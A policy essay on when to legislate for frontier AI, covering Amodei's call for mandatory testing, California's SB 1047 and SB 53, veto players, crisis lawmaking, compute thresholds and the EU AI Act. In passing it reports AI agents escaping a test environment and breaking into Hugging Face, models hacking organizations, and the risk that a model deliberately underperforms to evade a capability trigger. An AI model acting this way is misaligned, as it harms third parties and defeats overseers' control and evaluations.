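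He was writing during a rush of proposals. In *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, published the day before, Rinehart (2025) cited counts of 636 state AI bills in 2024 and 444 more pending by early February 2025. The original two-period example describes these bills well if many of them were guesses and some would have been hard to undo.

Rinehart also concedes that flexibility for regulators means uncertainty for companies, which often ask for federal legislation to reduce it. But he argues that a badly designed law passed to provide certainty could leave everyone worse off.

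His reply to people who think the risks are too high to wait is less convincing. He says that existing law already gives governments strong tools, that states should leave speculative risks to the federal government, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention." But if detection matters most, governments need to know what developers find in their laboratories, and developers have obvious reasons to keep some of that private, which is a good argument for a reporting statute. Leaving speculative risks to the federal government also doesn't help if Congress passes nothing.

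An agency that already has the authority to stop a dangerous release can wait for evidence and then act within days, while a government without that authority has to pass a statute first. Rinehart's finance analogy fits the agency much better, since the owner of an option can exercise it at will. A law that grants a power but lets officials decide when to use it can therefore create the flexibility he wants to protect.

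Draft federal guidance on cost-benefit analysis, quoted in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options*, makes a similar point about the value of deferring a rule to gather information. The same passage adds that regulating today to protect a natural resource can preserve future uses that nobody has thought of yet. So there are two decisions to keep open, one about the law and one about whatever the law protects, and Rinehart considers only the first.

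For AI, the decision to make a law is separate from the decision to release a technology that people may not be able to take back. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani model an activity that goes through costly testing before it is introduced. People keep learning about it afterward and can withdraw it if enough bad news arrives. Learning after release may be acceptable when a company runs a model on its own computers, because the company can switch it off. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy and the model can no longer be withdrawn. Waiting to regulate keeps the option of making a law open in both cases, but in the second it may close the more important choice of whether to release the model.

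### Amodei's account of when to stop waiting

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used some of the same reasoning in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to reach a different conclusion. He says that in 2023 and 2024 his company could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or escape human control, but not exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He argues that a detailed law written then would probably have created pointless paperwork while missing the most important dangers.

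Amodei's best evidence is Anthropic's own safety framework, a voluntary document the company can rewrite whenever it likes. He reports that with a rigid list of requirements for future models, it is very likely that unimportant items will take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks turn out not to be on the list. He says Anthropic has observed this several times. The 95% looks like an illustration rather than a measurement, but the experience is worth taking seriously. Anthropic understood the technology and wanted the rules to work, and it still guessed wrong. A legislature would have found the same mistakes harder to correct.

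Anthropic supported starting with a disclosure law. Developers would publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, and lawmakers would use that evidence to write narrower and better rules. This is the reporting law from the two-period example. It gives some protection, leaves later choices open and lets lawmakers learn more while they wait.

Amodei thinks that stage is over. He says Anthropic's Mythos model has shown that the cyber risks are real, and he thinks biological risks may follow soon. He now wants independent testers to examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. He compares the system to aircraft certification, and worries that governments'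 first steps are already "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

Anthropic sells the kind of model these rules would cover, so it is not a neutral judge of when regulation became sensible. Still, the change in Amodei's position is consistent with the option-value argument. He wanted to wait while the right rules were unknown and to act once he thought they were known. Rinehart's post, by comparison, does not specify what evidence would be enough to end the wait.

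Waiting for such evidence is a problem on Amodei's own timeline, because he writes that Congress can take several years to act. If it begins work only when the danger is undeniable, the public also goes without protection for those years. Suppose that in the two-period example a law takes one period to pass. A legislature that spends the first period learning and starts on the bill in the second gets nothing before the second period ends. One that commits to a framework at the start gets an expected 2. One that starts drafting at once but chooses the framework only at the end of the first period gets the full 10.

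It can be best to start legislating well before settling the details. Amodei suggests something like this for still more dangerous systems, which he thinks might eventually need controls closer to those on nuclear material. He would not impose such controls yet, but he wants governments to lay the foundations now so they can respond faster.

### The year between SB 1047 and SB 53

California provides an unusually clean test of whether waiting improves a law. Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 to deal with the same dangers, and Governor Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe," but he wanted time to learn where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, so that the law could be based on evidence.

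The experts Newsom then appointed published their findings in June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025). They called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Wiener said they had also found growing evidence of severe risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. According to SB 53, the report and legislative hearings reflected advances in what models could do.

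SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, which one would not expect if the main lesson of the year was that the danger had grown. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the new law dropped the shutdown requirement, mandatory audits, and the duties that applied before training began. It also gave developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report most incidents. SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm, which appears in the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

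A weaker law could still be reasonable despite evidence of greater danger if people had also learned that particular remedies would not work. There is some support for this. Critics considered SB 1047's shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The bill would also have required audits from January 2026, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wanted to wait until 2030 so that the new industry of AI auditors could grow large enough. The requirement to specify tests before training a model also looks vulnerable to the problem Amodei found in Anthropic's framework.

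But SB 1047's central duty was to take reasonable care, and developers would have written their own safety protocols to meet it. By Obidzinski and Deffains's reasoning, another year of study would have improved that broad duty less than the bill's precise rules.

SB 53 also did not resolve Newsom's objection to singling out the largest models. A year of study had not produced a better way to decide which models to cover. The law kept the compute threshold and added one for revenue. In the findings of the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

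He had also written that "adaptability is critical," but the later law was less adaptable than SB 1047, which would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027. Drafts of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general. In the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend a change, and the legislature has to pass it. This makes an outdated threshold harder to replace, which is a mistake if the legislature is unsure of its framework.

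Some of the weakening came after the experts had finished. The bill described in the committee's July analysis would have required developers to report a loss of control that damaged property. The law that Newsom signed two months later covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The committee had proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million, and the law set it at $500 million. One change strengthened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Negotiation is a more likely explanation for changes made this late than a year of research.

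SB 53's incident-reporting rule is narrower than SB 1047's, and the difference soon mattered. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026), OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under SB 53, a company must report a break-in like that only if it leads to a catastrophe or an injury, or if the model deceived its developer to defeat the developer's controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have been more likely to require a report, because it covered critical failures of technical controls, and models acting on their own without a user's request, whenever these demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

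SB 53 does have some advantages over SB 1047. Large developers must normally send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, while SB 1047 required a compliance statement once a year. SB 53 may also be easier to enforce before anything goes wrong, because the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation such as failing to publish a required report. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the earlier bill allowed fines for failing to take reasonable care only if the failure caused or materially enabled a critical harm. Otherwise, the state could only ask a court to order the company to comply.

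These improvements did not need a year of research either. SB 1047 already had provisions for published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protections. California could have passed those parts in 2024 and kept studying the rest, although Newsom had no such bill to sign.

After the veto of SB 1047, Wiener complained that developers faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, Legal Dive reported. Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 came out in 2025. If they met SB 1047's cost threshold, the bill would have required their developers to assess them for critical harms before release and take reasonable care to prevent those harms. No publicly known AI incident that year caused harm on the scale the bill was written to prevent, so the public's observable loss, which counts toward *D* in the test set out earlier, was small.

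However, one year without a disaster is weak evidence about the risk. With a 6% annual chance of disaster, the break-even point in the two-period example, 94 years in 100 would pass without one. The state also lost a year of incident reports, which might have shown how often developers were losing control of their models before the summer of 2026.

The veto spared developers some requirements that might have worked badly, so *F*, the total harm and cost under SB 1047, could be larger than the harm and cost of waiting for SB 53. Nobody has measured those costs. But several of the abandoned ideas came back within a year of SB 53's signing. Illinois required outside evaluation, the FRONTIER Act proposed annual audits and a 72-hour reporting deadline, and Amodei, who had mixed feelings about SB 1047, called for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases. This makes it hard to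 argue that California dropped these ideas because it had learned they were wrong, though the same rules might still have failed in 2025, when there were fewer qualified testers and less evidence about what to test for.

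## Slow procedure and laws made after a crisis

One governor's veto delayed California's AI legislation by a year, but in Congress the procedure itself normally causes delay. A bill has to pass the House and the Senate in identical form and then go to the president, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. The framers of the US Constitution meant lawmaking to be difficult, and defenders of slow AI legislation can give the same reasons.

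### Slowness by design

Alexander Hamilton defended the president's veto in *The Federalist 73*, one of a series of newspaper essays from 1787 and 1788 urging New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. The veto's main purpose, he wrote, was to let presidents protect their office from Congress, and its second was to stop bad laws passed "through haste, inadvertence, or design." Hamilton admitted that a power to stop bad laws can also stop good ones. He accepted that loss because he considered constant changes in the law the greatest defect of American government.

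Hamilton argued that when people in different situations examine a measure separately, they are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. His argument did not assume that a president would be wiser than Congress. Suppose three bodies each pass 80% of good bills and 40% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. If all three must agree, 51% of good bills and 6% of bad ones pass. Many useful laws are lost, but if good and bad bills are equally common, good laws outnumber bad ones eight to one, compared with two to one under a single chamber.

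This works only if each body judges a bill on its quality. If each of the three approves half the good bills and half the bad ones, an eighth of each will pass, and the proportion of good bills will not change. Blocking bills this way helps only if the average bill does more harm than good.

*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, applies the veto argument to AI. Londono writes that the next Congress wants heavy regulation, but its bills will have to get past a president who prefers a light touch, and that this should produce sensible laws. A veto used this way favors light regulation, which only someone who already agrees with Londono would equate with good regulation. Hamilton expected presidents to use the veto rarely, and to err by being too timid with it.

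*The Federalist 62*, probably written by James Madison, made a similar case for the Senate. It called "the facility and excess of law-making" a disease of American governments. It argued that nobody could know today what the law would be tomorrow, and that merchants would not risk money on a new trade that might become illegal, while "the moneyed few" profited by following every change. It conceded that the Senate's check on legislation might sometimes do harm.

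AI companies also need to plan, so Madison's point about merchants still has some force. But he saw amendments as evidence of earlier blunders, and even a well-drafted law on frontier AI will need them. He also assumed that policy stays the same when Congress does nothing, but AI policy has changed without Congress acting. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day in office (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). In May 2026 he called off the signing of his own order about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) concludes that as long as policy can change this easily, stability will have to come from Congress.

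The political scientist George Tsebelis set out a general theory of why policy is hard to change in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change policy. Change becomes harder when there are more veto players, when their views are further apart, and when those that are groups, such as parties or chambers, are more united internally. Each of these reduces the set of alternatives that all the veto players prefer to the status quo. Tsebelis does not treat the resulting stability as good in itself, because whether people want it depends on whether they like the status quo.

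The same veto players also make a law harder to repeal once it has passed. In the example above, suppose the single chamber repeals its bad laws after two years on average. It passes 40% of bad bills, so for every bad bill proposed, the public lives under a bad law for an average of 0.8 years. The three-body system passes only 6.4% of bad bills, but it does more damage if its bad laws last longer than twelve and a half years on average. Federal technology statutes can last that long, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is forty years old. Good laws last longer too, so the obstacles to repeal matter most for a law that legislators were unsure of when they wrote it.

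### Friction and bursts

In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner examined yearly percentage changes in categories of US federal spending since the Second World War. If the government had adjusted steadily to a stream of varied news, these changes should have roughly followed a bell curve. They found far more tiny changes than a bell curve would have, fewer moderate ones and more enormous ones.

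*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (2003), an earlier paper by Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen, compared this pattern of stability and sudden change across different stages of politics. It was weaker in election results and news coverage, where change is easy, than in lawmaking and budgets, where many people have to agree. The paper attributes the difference to institutional friction, which holds policy in place while pressure builds, until policy changes all at once.

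Suppose the need for new rules grows by one unit a year. A legislature that can act easily passes a small law each year and sees how it works. One that cannot act until the need reaches five units does nothing for four years and then passes a law five times as large. Both end up with the same amount of law, but the second legislature has had no chance to learn from smaller laws.

These findings weaken the idea that obstacles produce careful lawmaking. Hamilton's safeguard depends on the House, the Senate and the president making different mistakes at different times. After a disaster, they all respond to the same event and the same angry voters, so review by all three may catch only a few more mistakes than review by one. The findings do not show that large, sudden laws are worse than small ones, since a large change may be overdue.

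### Laws written after disasters

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made the best-known case against legislating in a crisis in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). Congress passed the act in July 2002, after accounting frauds brought down Enron and WorldCom. The House approved the final text 423 to 3 and the Senate 99 to 0. The act barred accounting firms from selling many consulting services to companies they audited, required audit committees of independent directors, and banned most company loans to executives.

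Romano compared these rules with the research available when Congress voted, and found that most of it gave little reason to expect better audits or better-run companies. In her account, people had been promoting the proposals for years for other reasons, and the scandals gave them a chance to get the proposals passed. *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) extended the argument to financial legislation generally, arguing that Congress acts during crises, when it understands least, and that the obstacles to legislation then keep its mistakes in place. She recommended sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and letting regulators waive rules that work badly.

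Robert Prentice and David Spence replied in 2007 that Romano had read the evidence selectively and that later studies supported several of the act's main provisions. John Coffee, of Columbia Law School, objected on different grounds in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), arguing that banks and large companies are always organized, while investors pay attention only after they have lost money. In his view, reformers can usually beat the lobbyists only soon after a crisis, so those who wait for calm are likely to get nothing. He also thought sunset clauses would let the industry dismantle a law once the public had lost interest.

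Coffee is persuasive about when laws can pass, and Gould and Van Loo's finding that Congress does too little to prevent financial crises supports him. But being passed after a crisis does not make the laws any better. The history of Sarbanes-Oxley also supports Romano's worry about correction. Its requirement that outside auditors check a company's internal financial controls was expensive for small firms, and Congress did not permanently exempt the smallest until 2010, in the Dodd-Frank Act, which was prompted by the next crisis.

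Drug regulation offers a more encouraging example. Congress had been arguing since 1933 about how to replace a weak law from 1906. In the autumn of 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Nobody had tested the mixture for safety, and the law did not require it. The act that Congress passed the following June required companies to submit evidence of safety to the government before selling a new drug. The deaths showed what the old law lacked, and because Congress had already worked on the bill for five years, it did not have to write a whole statute in a few months. But the long debate also meant that the law arrived after the deaths.

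Lawmakers writing a law after an AI disaster would probably know more about the danger that had just struck, but not about other dangers. After a cyberattack, they might write detailed rules on hacking and neglect biology. Even to address the danger that struck, they would need a reliable account of what went wrong. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the original FRONTIER Act would have created no power to demand documents or compel testimony about an incident. The Cyber Safety Review Board, the closest thing to an accident investigator for software, was based on an executive order, and a departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating a major breach of telephone networks. Without an investigator, Congress would depend heavily on the developer's version of events.

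In the test set out earlier, a law passed in panic raises *L*, the harm and cost that follow once the later statute applies. Anyone who counts delay as a safeguard has to include the chance that it ends in such a law.

### Rejecting a modest bill

In June 2025, just after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, University of Houston law professor Peter Salib published *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025). It warned people who say they want AI regulation but oppose particular bills about the danger of waiting. Salib was responding to Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who accepted that AI might cause mass casualties but had opposed RAISE or SB 1047 and favored stopping the states from legislating.

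Frazier had objected that RAISE used vague words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable," that its fines might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, that New York's attorney general lacked resources, and that there might not be enough auditors. Salib answered that nearly every law has such faults. He added that vague standards can even help when nobody yet knows which precautions work best, and that both bills let developers choose their own precautions. He thought critics should reject the bills only if they could describe a better law and had reason to expect Congress to offer it. He saw little sign of either, and predicted that rejecting the bills would lead to a worse law or none.

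He also doubted that state laws would conflict with one another. The first such law would have no others to conflict with, later states could copy it, and Congress could still override state laws if they went wrong.

The two-period example from the previous section helps show when Salib is right. Enacting a framework at once was worth 4 + 7.5*q*, where *q* is the chance of replacing it if it proves wrong. Waiting was worth 10*a*, where *a* is the chance that the legislature acts on what it has learned. If the same veto players make replacing a law and passing a first one equally unlikely, *a* equals *q* and enacting now is better whatever that chance is. Waiting can be better if passing a first law later is much easier than replacing a bad one. When *q* is 20%, for instance, *a* has to be above 55%.

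In California, *a* turned out to be high, because SB 53 followed within a year of the veto. Ball also had an answer to the charge that he could not describe a better law. During the fight over SB 1047, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* that he was not against regulating AI and had argued for reporting requirements on frontier models. SB 53 is largely a reporting law, and he called it a "victory for reasonable voices" in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. Rejecting the first bill had worked for Ball, but people who wanted SB 1047's duty of care lost it.

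Other opponents were harder to satisfy. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that technology companies were quietly resisting SB 53 as well, though less fiercely. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that RAISE left the attorney general to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. A narrower definition could fix that. The City Journal op-ed *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) argued that regulating models was the wrong approach, an objection that no redrafting of RAISE would have answered.

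Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar, had gone further than Salib the year before, arguing in *California's AI safety bill is under fire* (Lin, 2024) that the best way to improve SB 1047 was to make it law. This advice depends on amendments being easy to pass, so it suits a state with a cooperative legislature better than it suits Congress.

Salib's forecast has otherwise held up fairly well. New York and Illinois largely copied California, and Congress has still passed no law on frontier AI safety. He did not foresee that the Trump administration would begin vetting models within a year. By May 2026, Frazier and Rozenshtein were making an argument much like his, that the choice was between well-considered, contestable regulation now and "indiscriminate and panicked" regulation later. This was consistent with their long-standing preference for federal rules over state ones, but they no longer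 wanted to wait.

### Why comprehensive rules were not ready

The writer Anton Leicht welcomed the Senate's defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025 but doubted that anyone knew what comprehensive AI regulation should contain. Leicht wrote in *A Moving Target* that if the US government asked for the ideal policy, there would be no strong answer. It was unclear whether the law should cover models, the systems built on them or the companies, and whether it should set rules in advance or penalties afterwards.

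Leicht also saw no reliable way to find out in time. Purchases of computing power give little indication of the next method of building AI, because the same chips suit almost any method. Effects on jobs or growth are easier to observe, but a sudden jump in ability could do damage before those effects appear in statistics.

Leicht considered two ways around the problem. Lawmakers could pass measures that make sense however the technology develops, such as whistleblower protection, incident reports and outside testing. Leicht approved of these but thought them too small for the stakes. He also thought them bad politics, because a politician who warns of an enormous danger wants to offer an equally large solution. Alternatively, lawmakers could pass a law that takes effect only when AI reaches a stated ability. A vague trigger would leave companies unsure when the law applied, while a precise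 one could lead them to game the test, for example by having a model deliberately underperform. Legislators would also get little credit for a law with no immediate effect.

This is a good argument against a comprehensive code, but it does little to weaken Salib's case, because RAISE was much closer to the modest measures that Leicht accepts. The political worry has held up less well. Three states have now passed modest laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can track.

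### The response to Mythos

Anthropic's disclosure of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 partly tests these arguments. The company announced that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, some decades old. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) describes how Anthropic withheld the model from the public, briefed the government and worked with other companies to repair the flaws. The disclosure was a warning rather than a disaster, so it puts less pressure on lawmakers than the events Romano studied.

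Officials were unprepared, as Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI plan, told The Hill within days. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, reports that members' worries at a House subcommittee roundtable on 16 April ranged from federal workers' use of chatbots to sexual deepfakes and military AI that might refuse to kill. Amodei was at the White House the next day.

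| Body | Steps after the disclosure | Approximate time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Executive order, 2 June | 8 weeks | Voluntary testing |
| Illinois | Bill passed in May, signed 6 July | 13 weeks to signature | Law |
| House | Discussion draft, 4 June; bill, 23 July | 8 and 15 weeks | No law |
| Senate | Negotiations still under way in September | 5 months | No law |

Policy moved fastest where the fewest people had to agree, as Jones and Baumgartner's account of friction would predict. The president needed nobody's vote, so he could act quickly, but with less of the public deliberation that a statute normally requires. Frazier and Rozenshtein discuss the draft order's 90-day window for testing before release, but the version he signed asked companies for up to 30 days, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's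 stance*. The administration finished the detailed testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Illinois acted quickly because it had existing laws to copy. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, notes that the legislature modeled its law on those of California and New York. Mythos may have helped the bill advance, but most of the bill's content predates it.

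Eleven AI bills cleared committee in Congress over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Leading Republicans' reasons for not acting had little to do with defects in the bills. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Trump dismissed the danger as a "hoax," Speaker Mike Johnson thought the companies could regulate themselves, and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed to the crowded calendar. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, did object to the substance, opposing any weak federal standard that would override state laws. Overall, this looks more like obstruction that stops everything than the selective kind Hamilton had in mind.

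The proposals did become more precise, but only partly because of Mythos. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed mandatory government testing of the most powerful models in autumn 2025, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes. The House's July bill, which came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, shortened the June draft's deadline for reporting incidents and made a loss of control reportable even if nobody was hurt. Some of the changes made the bill worse. *Congress moves at tech pace* found that the July bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections and provided no money for the new oversight office.

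Anthropic revealed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organizations, the first in April, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Rep. Casar's office (2026). *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) attributes the Senate talks in September more to an Anthropic researcher's resignation than to Mythos. The election followed. These causes can't be separated, but each new event gave lawmakers something more specific to write about, and the three bills on offer by December were much stronger than the June draft.

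So far, repeated warnings without a catastrophe have led to better-developed bills and no panicked federal law. If a disaster comes in 2027, Congress will at least have texts to work from, as it did in 1938. Meanwhile, the executive branch keeps acting before Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, a requirement similar to one in the FRONTIER Act, which the House never voted on.

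## Whether early statutes fix the wrong framework

In the two-period example, guessing at a framework now was better than waiting if the legislature had more than an 80% chance of replacing a wrong guess. Defenders of delay doubt that the chance is anywhere near that high. They worry about lock-in, in which a legal framework persists after it has proved wrong because changing it is difficult or blocked.

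A flawed early statute can be hard to correct, partly because the people who can block a law can also block its amendment, and legislators usually have something more urgent to do. A company that has rebuilt its records to satisfy a bad rule cannot get the money back, and it may prefer to keep the rule while its competitors still have to pay to comply. Auditors who sell compliance services and officials whose powers depend on the rule can also gain from keeping it. Once other jurisdictions have copied the text, the legislature that wrote it can correct only its own version.

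Later AI legislation copied the 10^26 threshold from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order used it as a stopgap to decide which developers had to report to the government until the Commerce Department defined something better. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished. By then Scott Wiener had used the number in SB 1047. It went from there into SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, and it is still in use almost two years after Trump revoked the order. When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies" beyond California, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

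A statute has the wrong framework when it regulates the wrong thing or puts the duty on the wrong people, so that legislators can't fix it by changing a number, a date or a definition. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That is a wrong detail, which a broader definition of an incident would fix. Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, that small models might be as dangerous as large ones, was about the framework, because no compute threshold is right if danger does not depend on size.

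### Why lawmakers chose 10^25 and 10^26

Compute has practical advantages as a regulatory trigger. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and because it is expensive, a high threshold leaves out universities and most start-ups. For years, the models trained with the most compute were also roughly the most capable. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds on these grounds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter for selecting models for closer review. Sara Hooker is more skeptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number.

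Both numbers make most sense relative to GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, which outside researchers estimate took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 that December, and the Commission explained that this would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The American figure was about five times GPT-4's compute, high enough to exclude existing models but cover the next generation. Neither number was based on evidence about when a model becomes dangerous.

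In Europe, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose the risks the Act is aimed at. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue that its model does not pose those risks. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that does. California's threshold is part of a definition, so a developer whose model crosses it cannot argue for an exemption, and the state cannot designate a smaller model.

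### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to produce today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. If the yearly gain is *g*, the compute required after *t* years is 10^26 / *g*^*t*. The table also shows yearly gains of threefold, which is close to an earlier estimate by some of the same researchers, and tenfold.

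| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Months until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^24 | 12 |

If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, it falls by a factor of 27 over the 22 months between New York's first proposal and its first duties taking effect.

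The pace may have picked up since that estimate. OpenAI recently published figures for 13 of its models on log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Log-perplexity does not measure efficiency directly, because a company can also lower it by spending more on training.

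How much the decay matters depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to track the newest and most capable models was expected to keep covering them as training budgets rose, and people worried more that it would cover too many. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. But a fixed threshold works less well every year if it is meant to catch any model with a particular dangerous ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, because producing that ability takes less and less compute.

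### Leading models below California's threshold

The threshold was also missing some of the newest models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of those models had advanced the state of the art. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that the figure includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text. SB 53 counts that later training too, so the figure can fairly be compared with its threshold. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" models.

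Some of SB 53's duties apply to the company as a whole and others only to particular models, which complicates the effect on coverage. A company becomes a "frontier developer" by training, or starting to train, a single model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. Under the definition, it keeps that status even if its later models are smaller. Anthropic published a compliance framework under the law in December 2025 and has far more than $500 million in revenue, so it should remain a large frontier developer, which must maintain a safety framework and may not retaliate against whistleblowers.

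But the framework has to cover only models above the threshold, and the law requires transparency and incident reports only for those models. Anthropic could train the best model in the world with 9 × 10^25 operations and owe California no report when it released the model or when something went wrong. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, so the gap matters more for a company that wouldn't do so voluntarily. A company that has never crossed 10^26 operations has no duties under SB 53, however capable its models are. New York adopted the same thresholds, so its law has much the same weakness. The EU has less of this problem because its threshold is lower and is not a strict cutoff.

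California's legislators created part of this gap late in the process. An amendment to SB 53, listed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. Without it, the bill would apparently have covered a frontier developer's smaller models too.

At a sixfold yearly gain, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would keep it current for only 15 months. A detail that needs fixing that often is hard to tell apart from a flaw in the framework. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggest basing duties on the company instead, for example on how much it spends on AI research. The FRONTIER Act does this in part. A spending trigger goes out of date more slowly, but it would still miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

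A statute could also measure models more directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but noted that this loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A statute based on loss would therefore miss much of what makes a model useful or dangerous. OpenAI also measured its models on its own code, so a regulator would need a common test to compare companies.

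### The EU's redraft and postponement

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems by their use. For example, it classed software for screening job applicants as high-risk, but not spam filters. This framework was flawed because it had no proper place for general-purpose models, which have no single use.

The EU corrected its framework before the AI Act passed. The Council, which represents national governments, began discussing text on general-purpose systems in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The European Parliament proposed duties for foundation models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that autumn, but the negotiators agreed on a two-level system in December, 32 months after the original proposal. The correction was cheap because no company had yet spent money complying with the old version. This is good evidence for defenders of slow procedure,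 though the correction depended on ChatGPT arriving while the bill was still under negotiation.

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the EU institutions reached political agreement in May 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. It moved most of the duties to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

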